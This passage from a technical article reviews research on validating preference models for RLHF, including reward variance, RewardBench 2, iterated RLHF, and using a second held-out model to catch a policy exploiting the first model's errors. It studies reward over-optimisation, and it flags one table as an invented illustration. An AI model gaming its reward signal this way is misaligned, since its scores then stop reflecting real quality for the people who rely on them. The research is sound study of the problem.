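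Even on the hard pairs, accuracy could overstate a model's quality. A baseline that judges answers by their length got 59.8% of these pairs right, outscoring three of the nine preference models.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy can write only two answers and writes the better one with probability *p*. Policy-gradient training raises the log-odds of the better answer at a rate proportional to

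p(1 − p) × margin

A margin of 2 moves the policy a hundred times faster than a margin of 0.02, although both put the answers in the right order.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt, and prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten.

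An overtrained preference model has inflated margins, but doubling every margin would not help a model in these experiments, because the researchers first put all the models' scores on the same scale. A model's usefulness depends on how well it separates the answers this particular policy tends to write.

To test the theory, they trained five preference models for a policy based on Pythia 2.8B. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models, and replaced them with pairs from the policy itself for a varying share of the prompts. Another preference model labeled all the pairs and served as the ground truth.

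| Prompts with the policy's own pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer with an ordinary UltraFeedback validation set would choose the model in the last row, which is the worst of the five on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that models that do well on ordinary validation data but poorly on the policy's own answers produced poor policies and tended to cause over-optimisation. The shifted validation sets discussed earlier showed the same kind of reversal, but here the shift is towards the answers the preference model will have to score.

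They also built an artificial model that ranked every pair correctly but squeezed the scores together. The policy trained with it improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate models. Across all six models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's true improvement after one epoch of training. Accuracy on UltraFeedback had a correlation of −0.51, partly because of the artificial model. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

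Accuracy matters more the longer the policy trains. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect preference models than under the true reward, and sometimes fell. In another experiment, the public preference model with the highest reward variance produced the fastest-rising scores, but it was inaccurate, and the policy's true quality didn't rise as fast. For best-of-*n* sampling, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice, however small the margins between its scores.

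Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a similar difference between best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. They used 113 preference models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests. The results correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores, which are mostly accuracies. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 preference models. The weakest produced poor policies, but models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 could all raise the policy's average test result from 54.1 to around 60.

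Some high-scoring preference models did badly in PPO because they came from a different starting model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top-scoring preference model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the published model.

Their results are also relevant to the one-epoch rule. Eight of the 18 best preference models they trained had gone through the data twice, and the second epoch didn't inherently hurt the policies. But for each PPO run they reported the policy's best intermediate checkpoint, so the results don't show whether it declined afterwards. Two preference models that score equally well on this measure could behave quite differently under longer optimisation.

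### Do these results conflict?

The studies answer different questions, because the preference models they compare differ in different ways.

| Study | What differed between preference models | How the policy used them | Who judged the policy | Did the held-out measure predict quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Size and amount of data | Best-of-*n* | Gold model | Weak evidence that it did |
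| Coste and colleagues | Random seed | Best-of-*n* | Gold model | No |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Training steps | PPO | Similar preference models | Middling accuracy did best |
| LMArena | Nearly everything | DPO | People | Yes |
| Razin and colleagues | Source of the training pairs | Reinforcement learning | Gold model | Not by itself |
| Malik and colleagues | Starting model, data and settings | Best-of-16 and PPO | Benchmarks | Strongly for best-of-16, roughly for PPO |

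Much of the disagreement is about the size of the differences in accuracy. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the nine models' accuracies on hard prompts had a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the results are normally distributed, the correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and policy performance implies that the more accurate of two such models would produce the better policy about 75% of the time.

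Suppose a developer compares checkpoints whose accuracies have a standard deviation of only half a point. If accuracy has the same effect on the policy and other influences on it vary as much as before, the correlation drops to about 0.17. The more accurate checkpoint then produces the better policy only about 55% of the time. The real figure could be higher because checkpoints from one run have more in common than nine public models do, though noise in a small validation set would lower it.

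This is enough to reconcile the results of Coste and colleagues, who compared nearly identical models, with those of LMArena. It doesn't explain the accuracy paradox, where accuracies ranged over as much as 26 points, but the weak judges in that study are enough reason to doubt its result. Held-out accuracy is good evidence for rejecting a bad training recipe but poor evidence for choosing between neighbouring checkpoints. Training policies against successive checkpoints of one large preference model and having people compare the results would settle the question for early stopping, but none of these studies did that.

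### Scoring the policy with a second preference model

Researchers can also use held-out monitoring one stage later, when training the policy. In 2022, Anthropic split its comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each. It then trained a policy against the first model and used the second only to score the policy's answers during training.

The two models' scores rose together early in training but later diverged, with the first model scoring the policy higher. Anthropic interpreted the gap as a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. The second model was trained on different comparisons, so there was no reason to expect it to share those errors. Larger preference models were more robust.

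Splitting each score into three parts shows what the gap leaves out. The parts are true quality, an error that both models share, and an error specific to one model. Training against the first model raises its specific error, while the second model's specific error should stay near zero on average. Each figure in this invented run is the change since the start of training.

| Policy checkpoint | True quality | Shared error | First model's own error | First model's score | Second model's score |
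|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The gap between the two scores equals the first model's own error and excludes the shared error. Quality starts to fall after checkpoint 2, but the second model's score keeps rising until checkpoint 3 because the shared error grows faster than quality falls.

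The second model's score can be used to decide when to stop training the policy. Training continues for a few checkpoints after the score stops rising, in case the change is noise, and the checkpoint with the highest score is kept. In the example, this rule picks checkpoint 3, which is worse than checkpoint 2 but much better than checkpoint 4. Under the same rule, the first model's score would have let training continue. The rule uses the second model's score rather than the gap between the two scores because the gap can open while the policy is still improving, as it does at checkpoint 2.

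Two halves of one dataset share labellers, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. If the labellers favoured long answers, both of Anthropic's preference models would have learned to favour them too. A second model that started from a different language model and learned from other people's comparisons would share fewer errors with the first, but its score might also fall simply because those people had different preferences.

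Splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons for training each preference model. If the √(log *M*) curve holds, halving a dataset loses about 30% as much as cutting it to a tenth. Once researchers use the second model to choose a checkpoint, its scores are no longer an independent check on that checkpoint, just as a test set used to choose a model becomes a validation set. The final check therefore needs people or a third model. Anthropic describes human comparisons of policy snapshots as the rigorous test, but says they are slow and expensive.

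Training with a penalty for drift still requires deciding when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty just made the policy settle sooner, so its effect resembled early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

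Instead of stopping when the preference model becomes unreliable, a developer can collect comparisons of the policy's new answers and retrain the preference model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. Suppose a policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a fresh preference model in each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

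k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Two rounds add 0.69β*d* and four add 1.39β*d*, so each doubling adds the same amount. The formula must break down for very short rounds, and retraining doesn't help with errors that α already reflects, such as random noise in the scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, using a gold model in place of people. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the gold score below zero. The gap between the preference model's scores and the gold scores narrowed over later rounds. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

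Training each new preference model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training on only the latest comparisons worked less well, as did sampling from every round to keep the dataset the same size, so much of the benefit probably came from having more data. The first round's dataset was also below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found with other models, so a developer who starts with 100,000 comparisons may gain less from retraining.

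Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better preference model. Letting one round run too long can therefore harm later rounds, unless the developer restarts from the supervised model.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. As the policy moved beyond the answers in the preference model's training data, the mismatch between that model's scores and the gold scores grew again in every round.

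Before training on fresh comparisons, the developer can measure the old preference model's accuracy on them. This shows how well the model judges the current policy's outputs, which the original validation set can't show. The developer can then hold out some of the new pairs as the next validation set.

### InstructGPT's supervised model

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's supervised model, the starting point for reinforcement learning, by how a preference model scored its answers on the validation set rather than by validation loss. It kept training long after validation loss had reached its lowest point.

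The two measures disagree because validation loss on written examples depends on how much probability the policy gives to a labeller's exact words, while the preference model scores the answers the policy actually writes. A policy can become overconfident about wording, which raises its validation loss, and still write better answers.

Using the preference model to choose among a handful of checkpoints is less risky than training against it, because a choice among so few is far less likely to exploit the model's errors than thousands of updates that each push towards a higher score. Human ratings also improved with the extra training, and they were a further safeguard because they could have revealed a checkpoint that scored well only because of those errors.

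A developer can choose between preference-model checkpoints without training any policies. The developer samples, say, 16 answers from the starting policy to each of several hundred fresh prompts, and each checkpoint scores them. Wherever two checkpoints give different answers the top score, people compare those answers. This tests the checkpoints on the starting policy's answers, especially the best ones, where held-out pairs are least informative. It can't test how well a checkpoint will score answers that only a long reinforcement-learning run would produce.
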